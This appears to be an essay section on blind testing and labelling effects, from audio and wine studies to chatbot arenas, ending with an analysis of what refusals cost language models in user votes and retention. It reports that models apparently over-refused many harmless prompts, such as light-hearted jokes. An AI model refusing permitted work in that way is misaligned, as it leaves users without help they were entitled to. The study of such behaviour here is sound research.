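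Audio enthusiasts argued about this in *Stereophile* magazine after Les Leventhal criticised the statistics behind blind listening tests. David Clark, an engineer who helped develop the ABX comparator (the switching box used in such tests), replied that the critique was "misleading, erroneous" and bordering on incompetent (Atkinson and Clark, *Highs Lows Double Blind Testing*). Another correspondent then blamed the null results of Clark's own tests on too few trials. The arithmetic supports the complaint about small tests, which would often have missed an audible difference, but it does not show that the listeners could hear one.

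To show that two things are alike, an experimenter has to start by assuming that they differ by at least some amount that would matter, which reverses the usual burden of proof. This is called an equivalence test, or a similarity test in sensory science. The experimenter can conclude that the things are similar only if people do so badly at telling them apart that the assumption becomes implausible.

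Christensen gives an example with 100 duo-trio trials, in which the experimenter wants to show that fewer than a third of people can tell two things apart. If exactly a third could, about 67 answers would be right, counting lucky guesses, and the probability of 58 or fewer right answers would be 0.042. A score of 58 or below therefore lets the experimenter conclude that fewer than a third can tell them apart. The experimenter would reach that conclusion 96% of the time if there were no difference, but only 38% of the time if a fifth of people could tell, even though a fifth is less than a third.

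A score at or below chance does not by itself show that people can't tell two things apart. In another of Christensen's examples, subjects took 15 trials with three options each and got 4 right, one fewer than guessing would produce on average. Fifteen trials were too few for the experimenter to conclude that less than a fifth of people could tell the difference.

A limit of one-third discriminators in a duo-trio test corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, a difference large enough that people would get about 86% right in a forced-choice test. Two models could therefore pass as "similar" in the duo-trio test and still be easy to tell apart for a user who knew what to look for. Setting the limit as a value of d′ avoids this problem. The view that safety training does little harm apart from refusals predicts near-chance results on ordinary prompts, so only an equivalence test could properly support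 it.

### Keeping the test blind and fair

In a double-blind test, neither the subject nor the person running the session knows which sample is which. According to Enjoy the Music, an audio magazine, a tester who knows almost always influences the subject. In tests of language models, software that picks the samples and records the subject's answers removes most of this risk. It doesn't help if a researcher who knows which model wrote each sample chooses which prompts to keep after seeing the results.

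The order of samples can also affect judgements. ESN advises showing each sample equally often in each position, so that any advantage from coming first cancels out. In triangle tests, which use three samples, people comparing smells are biased against the middle one, probably because the nose adapts. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference test*, a study of 256 consumers, found that being the odd one out among three orange juices affected people's preferences, so an experimenter should be wary of asking people to find the odd answer and then say which answer they prefer.

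Training matters most when the difference is small. Audio testers let subjects practise with the equipment and hear examples of the fault they must detect, because untrained people may miss something that becomes obvious once someone points it out. They also limit session length, since tired subjects start to guess. However, ESN says a trained panel should never judge preference, because its members no longer behave like ordinary consumers. A study of language models would therefore need trained readers to find out whether any difference is perceptible, and separate, untrained users to find out whether it matters to them.

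Even a double-blind test fails if something other than the samples gives the answer away. In 1977, members of an audio club in Michigan found this problem in an early switching box. The box made a short gap in the sound whenever it changed from A to B. If X was A, switching from A to X made no gap, so a listener could identify X without hearing any difference in sound quality. The builders fixed this by adding the same 50-millisecond gap to every switch. Clark described the system in *High-Resolution Subjective Testing Using a Double-Blind Comparator* (1982), along with standards for matching the two signals and other controls.

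Many cues of this kind can identify a language model. One model may produce text faster, a cue that Askell and colleagues took care to remove. A model may also state its own name or its maker's, or favour bullet points. When subjects compare a model with a copy modified to stop refusing, the most obvious cue is a refusal. A subject who sees the model on the left refuse will know which one it is for the rest of the conversation, so any later judgement of its prose is no longer blind.

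A test of whether people can tell the two models apart in ordinary use should include refusals, but a test of whether they can do so from the other answers alone has to leave refusals out. The second test should preferably also give each subject a new pair of unlabelled conversations for every prompt.

### Machines can identify models from one-word answers

Computers can use answers that would mean nothing to most people to tell models apart. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, October 2026) describes a way to do this by asking a model to name a smell, a bird or a poet in one word. Most models give similar answers, but each also has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. For instance, a model that once answered "petrichor" when most others answered "lavender" is likely to answer "petrichor" again.

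Parikh collected answers to 96 such questions from 94 models and counted how often each model gave each answer to build a profile of it. To identify an unknown model, the program calculates how probable the model's answers would be under each of the 94 profiles and picks the best match. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

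In a blind test, the program received answers from ten of the models under random code names. The models were served by a different company from the one Parikh had used to build the profiles. The program recorded its guesses before anyone read the key. It identified all ten models from two answers to nearly every one of the 96 questions, and eight when limited to the 20 most useful questions. In a separate experiment, telling a model to act as "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

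The program gets its advantage by combining many weak clues. With only five one-word answers, it was right 28% of the time. A voter who sees one pair of answers also has little to go on, and has no table of 94 models' habits to consult. Someone who uses the same model every day for months may build up something like a profile of it, and so could notice a difference they would miss in a single comparison. Parikh tested no human judges, so the result does not show how well people would do.

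It is also weak evidence about matched pairs. None of the 94 models was a copy with refusals removed, and the prompt "name a bird" gives a model no reason to refuse. Removing refusals might leave such answers almost unchanged, and the program would then have trouble distinguishing a pair that a person could tell apart with one dangerous request. Software can also detect differences that have nothing to do with quality. Parikh cites an earlier method, IRIS, which could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers running the same model.

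Identification by machine can still help anyone planning a blind test with people check that they have the right models. Parikh examined 96 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve models) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 92 matched the model they were listed as serving. One listed as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, was serving Google's Gemma 4. When Parikh requested Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, the billing records for four out of ten requests matched that endpoint. Anyone comparing Maverick with an uncensored copy this way would sometimes have been comparing the copy with Gemma 4 instead.

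## How far labels and expectations change what people perceive

Researchers have people judge the same things with and without labels to see how much the labels change their judgments. They have done this with loudspeakers, recordings, violins and wine, and more recently with AI systems.

### Loudspeakers behind a screen

Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, asked 40 employees of Harman International, an audio company, to rate four loudspeakers, three of them made by Harman. A cloth screen hid the loudspeakers from 25 of the listeners. The other 15 could see them and learned each one's brand, model and price before the music started. Both groups heard the same four excerpts at matched volume.

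Even untrained listeners could easily hear that the loudspeakers differed. The experiment therefore measured how much labels change people's preferences, but did not show whether labels make people hear differences that aren't there.

Both groups preferred the two large, expensive Harman models to the other two loudspeakers. The listeners who could see the loudspeakers also preferred a competitor's prestige model to a small, cheap plastic system from Harman, but those who couldn't see them had no such preference. Many of those who could see the small system admitted afterwards that they had expected it to sound worse.

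Seeing the loudspeakers also made listeners less sensitive to real differences in sound. Toole and Olive moved the loudspeakers between rounds, which changes how they sound in a room. Listeners who couldn't see the loudspeakers had strong preferences in one arrangement and no clear ones in the other, while those who could see them gave nearly the same ratings both times. Similarly, someone who believes an uncensored model is smarter might not notice when it makes more mistakes.

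In a second experiment, four experienced listeners rated the loudspeakers blind, then repeated the whole test with the screen removed. They had no strong preferences in the blind test. The table shows how their ratings changed when they could see the loudspeakers.

| Loudspeaker | What listeners could see or were told | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two large Harman models | The biggest and most expensive, made by their employer | Up by a moderate amount |
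| The competitor's model | A prestige product, slightly smaller and cheaper | Up slightly |
| The small Harman system | Tiny, plastic and fairly cheap | Down slightly |

Toole and Olive concluded that telling listeners which loudspeaker was playing changed the ratings about as much as any physical factor they had tested, including the differences between the loudspeakers. Experience did little to protect listeners from this bias. But they cautioned that the biases might have been stronger or weaker if the products had differed more, since all four loudspeakers were fairly good. The listeners also had an unusual reason to favour one brand.

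If a safety-tuned model and its uncensored copy give similar answers to ordinary prompts, a label could easily affect people's perceptions more than the remaining difference does. The label would matter less when one model refuses and the other answers.

### A small difference that training makes easier to hear

High-resolution audio formats store sound more precisely than a CD and can include higher frequencies. Audio magazines had described the improvement as obvious. In 2007, Meyer and Moran, in *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop*, reported a year of ABX tests, run with help from about 60 members of the Boston Audio Society and many others. The subjects, who included recording engineers and dedicated audiophiles, compared the output of a high-resolution disc player with the same signal after it had passed through a CD-quality recorder.

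Listeners were right in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The best individual score was 8 out of 10, which one person achieved once. Listeners could reliably detect the CD recorder only by its faint background noise, when no music was playing and the volume was very high.

But Meyer and Moran also noticed that nearly all the high-resolution discs sounded better than most CDs, "sometimes much better". They attributed this to the engineers, who did not have to compress the music to suit cheap systems because the discs sold to a small market of careful listeners with good equipment. Buyers who thought these discs sounded better were therefore right, though the format was probably not the reason.

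Users of uncensored models could make the same mistake. They might like a style that the model learned from new training conversations but attribute their preference to the lack of refusals.

A larger body of evidence suggests that people can barely hear a difference between the formats. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments, with more than 400 participants and over 12,500 trials in total. On average, people were right 52.7% of the time (95% confidence interval: 51.0% to 54.4%). A listener who heard the difference on about one trial in 19 and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

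Individual experiments varied widely around that average, from 47% to 75%. Training explained much of the variation. People did much better in experiments where researchers told them what to listen for, played them examples or gave them their results in practice sessions than in those with little or no training. Longer samples may have helped too. People were right 57% of the time in experiments with long samples or long pauses between them, against 52% in those with short ones, but many of the experiments with long samples also trained their subjects. Queen Mary University of London's *Hi Res Audio Meta Analysis* (2016) quotes Reiss saying that listeners often needed more than 30 seconds with each sample.

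Meyer and Moran could easily have missed an effect this small. If people's true success rate were 52.7%, a test with 554 trials would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, and it would take around 2,100 trials to raise that chance to 80%. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the average Reiss found, though it does rule out the obvious improvement the magazines described, at least for the listeners and equipment they tested.

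Reiss also criticized their experiment because some of the discs may not have contained any high-resolution sound, the number of trials varied from person to person, and A was always the high-resolution source. In addition, if all of the 55 or more people tested had been guessing, about nine should have scored at least 7 out of 10, but only three did. A result that low would happen by chance about once in a hundred such experiments, which suggests some flaw in this one.

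The positive finding has weaknesses too. Reiss acknowledged that researchers may have left small experiments with null results unpublished, and Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* (2019) reports that some critics thought the studies were cherry-picked. Cherry-picking seems a less serious worry than unpublished results, because Reiss included all the published experiments that supplied enough data, and the result held up under several other ways of selecting and analysing them.

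This history is a reason to distrust both enthusiastic users' claims about language models and a single null result. The models could differ on ordinary prompts, but by far less than users' descriptions suggest.

### Violins and wine

Violinists have long believed that old Italian instruments, especially those by Antonio Stradivari, sound better than new ones. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues tested this belief at an international competition in Indianapolis for their paper *Preferences among old and new violins*. According to National Geographic, 21 professional violinists played six violins in a dimly lit hotel room. Three were new, and three were by Stradivari or the equally famous Guarneri "del Gesù".

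When the players tried the violins in pairs, they were as likely to prefer a new one as an old one. When they could choose from all six, 13 of the 21 players (62%) would have taken home a new one. If each had picked a violin at random, 13 or more would have chosen a new one about 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that players prefer new violins. However, it is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for old ones.

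Fritz told Discover that the players "were fully convinced they could tell the difference, and they couldn't". Their confidence came from years of playing, listening and talking to other musicians, but they had rarely if ever tested it without knowing which violin they held. People who use chatbots every day have similarly formed their opinions through experience, with little chance to test them without knowing which model they are using.

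Joseph Curtin, one of the two lead researchers, makes violins professionally, so he had an interest in the outcome. Six instruments are also too few to represent all old and new violins. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that listeners favoured Stradivari's violins in blind tests with recordings, where they could switch freely between instruments. It argues that live tests make people rely on their memory of the previous instrument and do not match the loudness of the two. Both problems would also affect someone who chats with one model today and another tomorrow.

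A price label can change how much people enjoy the same wine. In a 2008 experiment, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues told 20 people they were tasting five wines at different prices, and scanned their brains as they tasted. There were only three wines, two of which appeared twice under different prices. People rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and a brain region associated with pleasure was more active. When they later tasted the wines without prices, they no longer preferred the samples that had carried the higher price.

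The brain scans suggest that people may really have enjoyed the expensive wine more, rather than just saying what they thought they ought to say. If the same is true of language models, a user who praises an uncensored model may be describing the experience honestly and accurately, even if the safety-tuned version under the same name would have given them the same experience.

### AI systems that did nothing

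Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested whether people would give credit to an AI that did not exist. They recruited 369 people to rearrange scrambled letters into words. They told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty after each mistake, and others that it would measure their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to match. The rest expected no help. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the instructions or made little effort, which left 255.

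People who believed that the AI was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than those who expected no help, and rated their performance higher afterwards, but the two groups solved nearly the same share of the puzzles (71.1% and 70.6%). The webcam story did not reliably change expectations or ratings in this experiment.

In a second experiment, each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in either order. Before starting, the 75 people in the final analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. Afterwards they were less optimistic about both conditions, but still rated themselves higher with the AI. They had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without. This experiment is closer to how people compare models at home, where the same person tries both and knows which is which.

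Labels can also lead people to perceive a specific feature. In the first experiment, Kosch and colleagues asked participants how well the puzzles had adapted to their stress. On a scale from 5 to 35, people who had heard the webcam story gave an average score of 19.1, compared with 15.1 for those who expected no help. People who thought the AI responded to their mistakes gave an average of 16.6, which was not reliably different from the score of the group that expected no help. A user who hears that a model is "uncensored" might likewise find its answers franker.

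A warning does not always remove this optimism. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen, once with an AI supposedly switched on and once with it off, though again there was no AI. Before the task, about half of them read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The others read that it was unreliable, had made performance worse and had increased stress.

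Both groups thought the AI helped. On average across estimates made before and after the task, people put their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. These estimates did not clearly differ between the positive and negative descriptions. People also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding 7 milliseconds faster and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. But only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed an AI was adjusting the task, so the experiment may understate the effect of a claim that people believe.

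Some people may not have read the negative description carefully, so Kloft and colleagues tested this in an online study. All 90 participants read the negative description, and half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who had to pass this check expected to get only about 3 more letters right with the AI than without it, compared with about 20 more for the others. But those who passed the check still expected to be faster with the AI and to perform better overall.

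These results suggest that people's existing beliefs can matter more than a description they read just before a test. A neutral introduction may not have much effect on someone who has spent months in forums where everyone agrees that safety training makes models stupid. That is a reason to hide which model is which, since asking people to keep an open mind may not be enough. But the two experiments compared an AI with no AI, and people may hold weaker beliefs about the difference between two chatbots.

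In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each of 310 people that the same mental health chatbot was caring, was manipulative or had no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Most people accepted the caring or neutral description, but fewer than half of those told that the chatbot was manipulative believed this.

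### The same model under a better or worse name

In July 2026, Morabito and colleagues published an experiment that varied a chatbot's reputation separately from its ability. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, participants saw a web page describing a model from the same company, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, another third about a better model, and the rest about a weaker one.

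Participants rated the model's intelligence, usefulness and ease of use before they had typed anything.

| Model on the web page | Intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| The real one | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Weaker than the real one | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The difference between 5.46 and 4.79 is 0.66 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about a better model would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 68% of the time. Most of the gap came from the description that undersold the model. People who read about a better model gave only slightly higher ratings than people who read an accurate description, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

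The negative description worked here, though it had failed for Kloft and colleagues, possibly because people readily believe that a newer model is better than an older one, while the claim that an AI makes people worse at a task contradicts what most of them expect. The complaint that a safety-tuned model has been "lobotomized" is more like the claim about newer and older models, because it compares the model with one that people already believe is better. Someone who accepts the complaint is therefore much like a person who read a negative description of the model before using it.

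After rating the model, participants spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks: trying to recreate a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. People who had expected a better model than they got lowered their ratings, and people who had expected a worse one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

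Morabito and colleagues did not publish each group's average rating after use, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. Because a weak model is easier to oversell, two-thirds of the oversold group used one of the two weakest models, while two-thirds of the undersold group used one of the two strongest. Some of the narrowing was therefore probably due to people noticing how good their model was. The imbalance also makes the remaining gap more striking, since the oversold group mostly used weaker models and still gave higher ratings.

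The descriptions did not measurably affect the quality of the finished work. GPT-5 graded each piece without access to the page the participant had seen, and its scores rose with the ability of the real model, except on the picture task, where the same image generator drew every picture. Three human raters also graded a sample. They agreed only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.30, and about as much with GPT-5, so the grading could have missed a small effect.

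The descriptions did change how people used the models, most clearly in the last task. People who thought they had a top model sent more messages, kept them shorter, and asked it to try again. Those who thought they had a weak model wrote longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas. The first group's final phrases were about twice as similar to the model's own wording as the second group's. A label can therefore change what a model writes by changing what the user asks for, so two people could use the same model under different names and honestly report that it behaved differently.

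The best predictors of whether someone's opinion of the model rose or fell were whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in using it. The quality of their work did not predict the change. Morabito and colleagues concluded that, even after finishing all three tasks, users were still rating how the model had been presented to them rather than the model itself.

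That conclusion is a little too strong. A person who says a model exceeded expectations will naturally say that their opinion of it has risen, so a close relation between the two answers is not surprising. The weak relation with quality may be partly due to the rough grading. Each participant also used only one model, so they couldn't compare it with another, as people who switch between two models can.

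Morabito and colleagues also warned that public leaderboards based on users' votes partly measure expectations, but their experiment did not test this. All their participants saw a model's name before rating it, while voters in an arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, normally see the names only after voting. Expectations could still affect votes if voters recognise a model from its style, which participants in this experiment did not have to do.

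### What the word "uncensored" might do

None of these experiments told people that a model was censored or uncensored, so they do not measure the effect of that label, but they give some reasons to think the effect could be considerable.

Users can check the "uncensored" label by asking for something that ordinary chatbots refuse, which will often show within a minute that the model behaves differently. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, the AI that raised people's ratings was the one that was supposed to respond to mistakes, which was also the one they could most easily have checked. After seeing an uncensored model answer a forbidden question, a user may be more willing to believe other claims about it, such as that it reasons better or writes livelier prose. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by labeling a safety-tuned model "uncensored" and giving people only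 harmless tasks.

Users also choose the label themselves, whereas the participants in these experiments read whatever description the researchers assigned to them. Someone who has searched for an uncensored model, downloaded several gigabytes of files and got it working has a reason to hope it was worth the trouble. The participants had no such stake. But an enthusiast who has tried dozens of models may be harder to impress than someone doing a short online study. Morabito and colleagues found that people who used chatbots often, or felt comfortable with them, were about as easily swayed as anyone else, but they did not ask about experience with particular models.

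Labels don't always have large effects, as the study of warnings about a flattering chatbot showed. But people may also be poor at judging the accuracy of answers. The label effect that Morabito and colleagues measured before use was about four times as large as the gap between people's ratings of correct and incorrect answers in *When Should I Trust This?*, the study of reliability labels. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different things, but it suggests that a model's reputation could easily hide a modest loss of accuracy or make people perceive one that isn't there.

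Real differences may remain even when a label changes ratings, as they did for the loudspeakers. If the label "uncensored" adds half a point to a model's ratings, the model may still be better than its safety-tuned original by another half point. Only a comparison without labels can separate the two.

### When users were right

Complaints made without a blind comparison can be correct, even when the company's own tests show nothing wrong. In August and early September 2025, many users said that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, and some suspected that the company was deliberately serving weaker models to save money. Expectation was a plausible explanation, since people were reading one another's complaints online and nobody was comparing the models blind.

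On 17 September, Anthropic confirmed in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that three bugs had been making answers worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with how the software picked the most probable next token. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

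The company's routine evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bugs also overlapped and affected different users at different times, so some people reported a clear decline while others saw none. An outsider could easily have thought that those who reported a decline were imagining it.

The models' names did not change during those weeks, so users had no new label leading them to expect worse answers. This makes their complaints better evidence than praise for a model that people downloaded because of its label. Users were also judging hundreds of answers in their own work, often by a clear standard such as whether the code ran. But they could not tell from the answers what had gone wrong, and some wrongly blamed a deliberate downgrade. The cause was three bugs, none of them related to safety training.

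## What refusals cost in blind votes

Many people have voted on refusals in arenas without knowing which model wrote them. These votes show how people react when one of two answers is a refusal, although the two answers don't come from a model and its own uncensored copy.

### How an arena works

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known arena, which opened in April 2023 and later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one model seems better. The site names the models only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes.

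To keep the models anonymous, Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. That removes an answer beginning "I am Claude" but not a refusal such as "I can't help with that", which may help a regular user identify the model nearly as well.

The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor one score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. A program then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, the formula is

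expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the model's score minus its rival's. A model with the same score as its rival should win 50% of the time, one that is 100 points ahead 64%, and one that is 400 points ahead 91%. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with powers of e instead of 10, so their scores need multiplying by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale. When two models are almost level, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points.

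Arena still uses Bradley–Terry scores. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena (2026) may show new and leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the scores. However, an overall score averages over everything visitors ask, so it cannot show whether a model lost votes by refusing a few prompts or by answering many slightly worse.

### How people vote on refusals

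*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one prompt and one answer from each of two models. Pasch left out longer conversations, in which users might have been rephrasing a request to get around a refusal.

Pasch sorted 3,500 answers by hand into five categories, then used them to train and test a classifier that sorted the rest. The classifier chose the right category for 88% of the test answers. An ethical refusal declines a request because of safety, law or morality. A technical refusal declines it because of a stated limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same kinds of concern but still attempt an answer. Pasch called everything else a normal answer.

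| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won, and they almost never beat a normal answer. Pasch gives a single figure for ties, 41%, although the site has a separate button for "both are bad". Many of those ties may therefore come from voters who disliked both answers, so the figure may overstate how acceptable voters found the refusals.

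Technical refusals did better. Pasch suggests that people more readily accept a limit on what a model can do than a judgement on what they asked. Technical refusals may also do better because they are sometimes the best answer available. If neither model can look up the gold price, one that gives a figure has made it up, and some voters will notice.

Ethical disclaimers reduced a model's chance of winning even when it still answered. Their overall win rate of 38% obscures this because it includes wins against rivals that refused. Against normal answers, ethical disclaimers won only 27% of the time, whereas two normal answers facing each other would each win about 35% if they tied as often as usual. Pasch also ran a regression that adjusted for which models were competing, what type of answer the rival gave, and how long and relevant both answers were. In that regression, an ethical disclaimer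 lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 11, while an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 points and raised the chance of losing by 32.

Voters therefore penalized cautious answers roughly a quarter as much as refusals. Some of that penalty may not be due to the warnings, because Pasch's category includes partial and hypothetical answers as well as full answers with a warning.

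### Which requests the models refused

Pasch used OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags text about subjects such as violence, hate and crime, to check the prompts that drew ethical refusals. The filter left 70% of them unflagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. The models probably over-refused in many of these cases, though a filter can also miss a harmful request.

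| Prompt that the model refused | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged for illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged for violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Flagged for sexual content | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Refusals of illegal requests did best, and Pasch concluded that people are more willing to accept a refusal when the reason for it is obvious. That may be true, but the result could also arise because the rival model is more likely to refuse too when a request is plainly illegal. A voter choosing between two refusals will often call a tie or pick the more polite one. The high rate of ties fits this explanation, and the breakdown by subject does not adjust for whether the rival also refused.

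The two explanations predict different results when a safety-tuned model is matched against an uncensored copy of itself. If voters accept justified refusals, the safety-tuned model should lose relatively few votes by refusing illegal requests. If its refusals did well only because rivals also refused, it would lose heavily to the copy that answers.

### How much refusing lowers a score

We can estimate from Pasch's figures how much refusals lower a model's overall win rate. Counting a tie as half a win, an ethical refusal scores 0.08 + 0.41/2 = 0.285 and a normal answer scores 0.36 + 0.31/2 = 0.515, a difference of 0.23. Refusing 2.66% of prompts therefore lowers a model's win rate by 0.0266 × 0.23, or about 0.6 percentage points (about 4 Elo points), compared with never refusing. Refusing 10% of prompts would lower it by 2.3 percentage points, or 16 Elo points.

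This assumes that the two models are otherwise equally good, and that the rival refuses these prompts about as often as rivals did in Pasch's data. Refusals occur on unusual prompts, which the other model may well refuse too, so they seem to hurt a model less than they would against a rival that always answers. Pasch's regression partly corrects for this and estimates that a refusal loses the model 0.35 of a win.

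An uncensored copy would answer nearly everything, so the most relevant figure is that ethical refusals won 4% of votes against normal answers. If all the other votes were losses rather than ties, a refusal would score 0.04 and an equally good answer would score 0.5, so refusing lowers the expected score by at most 0.46.

| Share of prompts refused | Elo cost from the plain averages | Elo cost from the regression | Upper limit against a model that always answers |
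|---|---|---|---|
| 2.66% | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 50% | 81 | 126 | 173 |

The figures in the top row are too small to show up clearly in a ranking. In sample results published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind its leaderboard, five models from 2025 were within about 8 points of one another, and each score had a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. A loss of 4 points could move a model down a place or two, but it would be indistinguishable from chance. An experimenter would need about 36,000 votes between the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 percentage points. A few dozen votes would be enough if one model refused every prompt and the other refused none.

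The bottom row describes someone whose work often touches on sensitive subjects, such as a crime novelist who gets a refusal on every second request. The safety-tuned model would be far behind for that person. Refusals can therefore barely affect a model's average score and still make it nearly useless to some users.

The classifier's mistakes make these figures somewhat uncertain. If it labelled some normal answers as refusals, those answers would have raised the average for refusals, and the true penalty for refusing would be larger than the first column suggests.

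### Whether people stop using a model that refuses

A user who votes against a model for refusing may still keep using it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to measure whether people carry on after a refusal. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, using only prompts with at least a slight sign of risky content.

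The logs covered 15 models, some with two different groups of users, and 13 of the resulting data sets were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop for the January 2024 version was 9.8 points.

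Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would often have exaggerated how much refusals drive users away, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but Kireyev's adjustments reduced this gap to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

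Kireyev points out that Pasch made no such causal adjustment. The problem is less serious for votes, because both models in an arena receive the same prompt from the same person, so an impatient user or an awkward request affects both answers. But Pasch's figures still depend on how the rival model responded to the prompt.

Sending another message is also an ambiguous sign. Users of GPT-3.5-turbo seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the difference could be chance. When their next message contained any text, it repeated the refused request or pushed it further 78% of the time. Someone who gets a good answer, meanwhile, may leave satisfied. Votes are better evidence of what people like, but judging by the logs, many people who dislike a refusal don't give up on the model because of it.

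People who give up on a model that refuses can choose a less restrictive one. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to estimate how refusals would affect market shares. They found that proprietary models gave better answers than open ones and held larger shares, but refused more often. Those refusals allowed weaker open models to compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain a larger share.

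When an open model beats a commercial one in a blind vote, it may have won because the commercial model refused, even though its answer would be judged the worse one on an ordinary prompt. Users who switch to an open model for this reason get fewer refusals, but they may get somewhat worse answers to everything else they ask.

### How the model refuses

People dislike some kinds of refusal less than others. In Pasch's data, adding one standard deviation of length raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, a large gain when the average is 8%. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. But Pasch seems to have calculated the standard deviation of length from answers of all kinds, and most refusals are short, so a refusal would have to be unusually long to gain 9 points. Models may also write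 longer refusals to particular kinds of request, so voters may not have been responding to length itself.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the type of refusal. The researchers gave 480 participants a series of chatbot requests and told them what motive to imagine for each. For instance, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted book or to turn them into something offensive. The chatbot gave one of five responses that GPT-4o had written in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something safer, partial compliance or a full answer. Participants rated each response on measures such as how helpful or frustrating it was, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

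Full answers got the best ratings and flat refusals the worst. Partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply without an explicit refusal, lowered people's opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal. Refusals with reasons and offers of something safer came in between. The imagined motive made very little difference by itself.

Partial compliance might do worse in an arena, where voters would see a full answer beside the vague one and could tell what the vague one left out. Zheng and colleagues showed participants one response at a time. The participants were also role-playing motives they did not have, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took the role.

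Developers have mostly not adopted partial compliance. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested used it less than other kinds of refusal, and reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 responses to users' requests, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. Voters in Pasch's data liked that kind of refusal least.

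### Language models as judges

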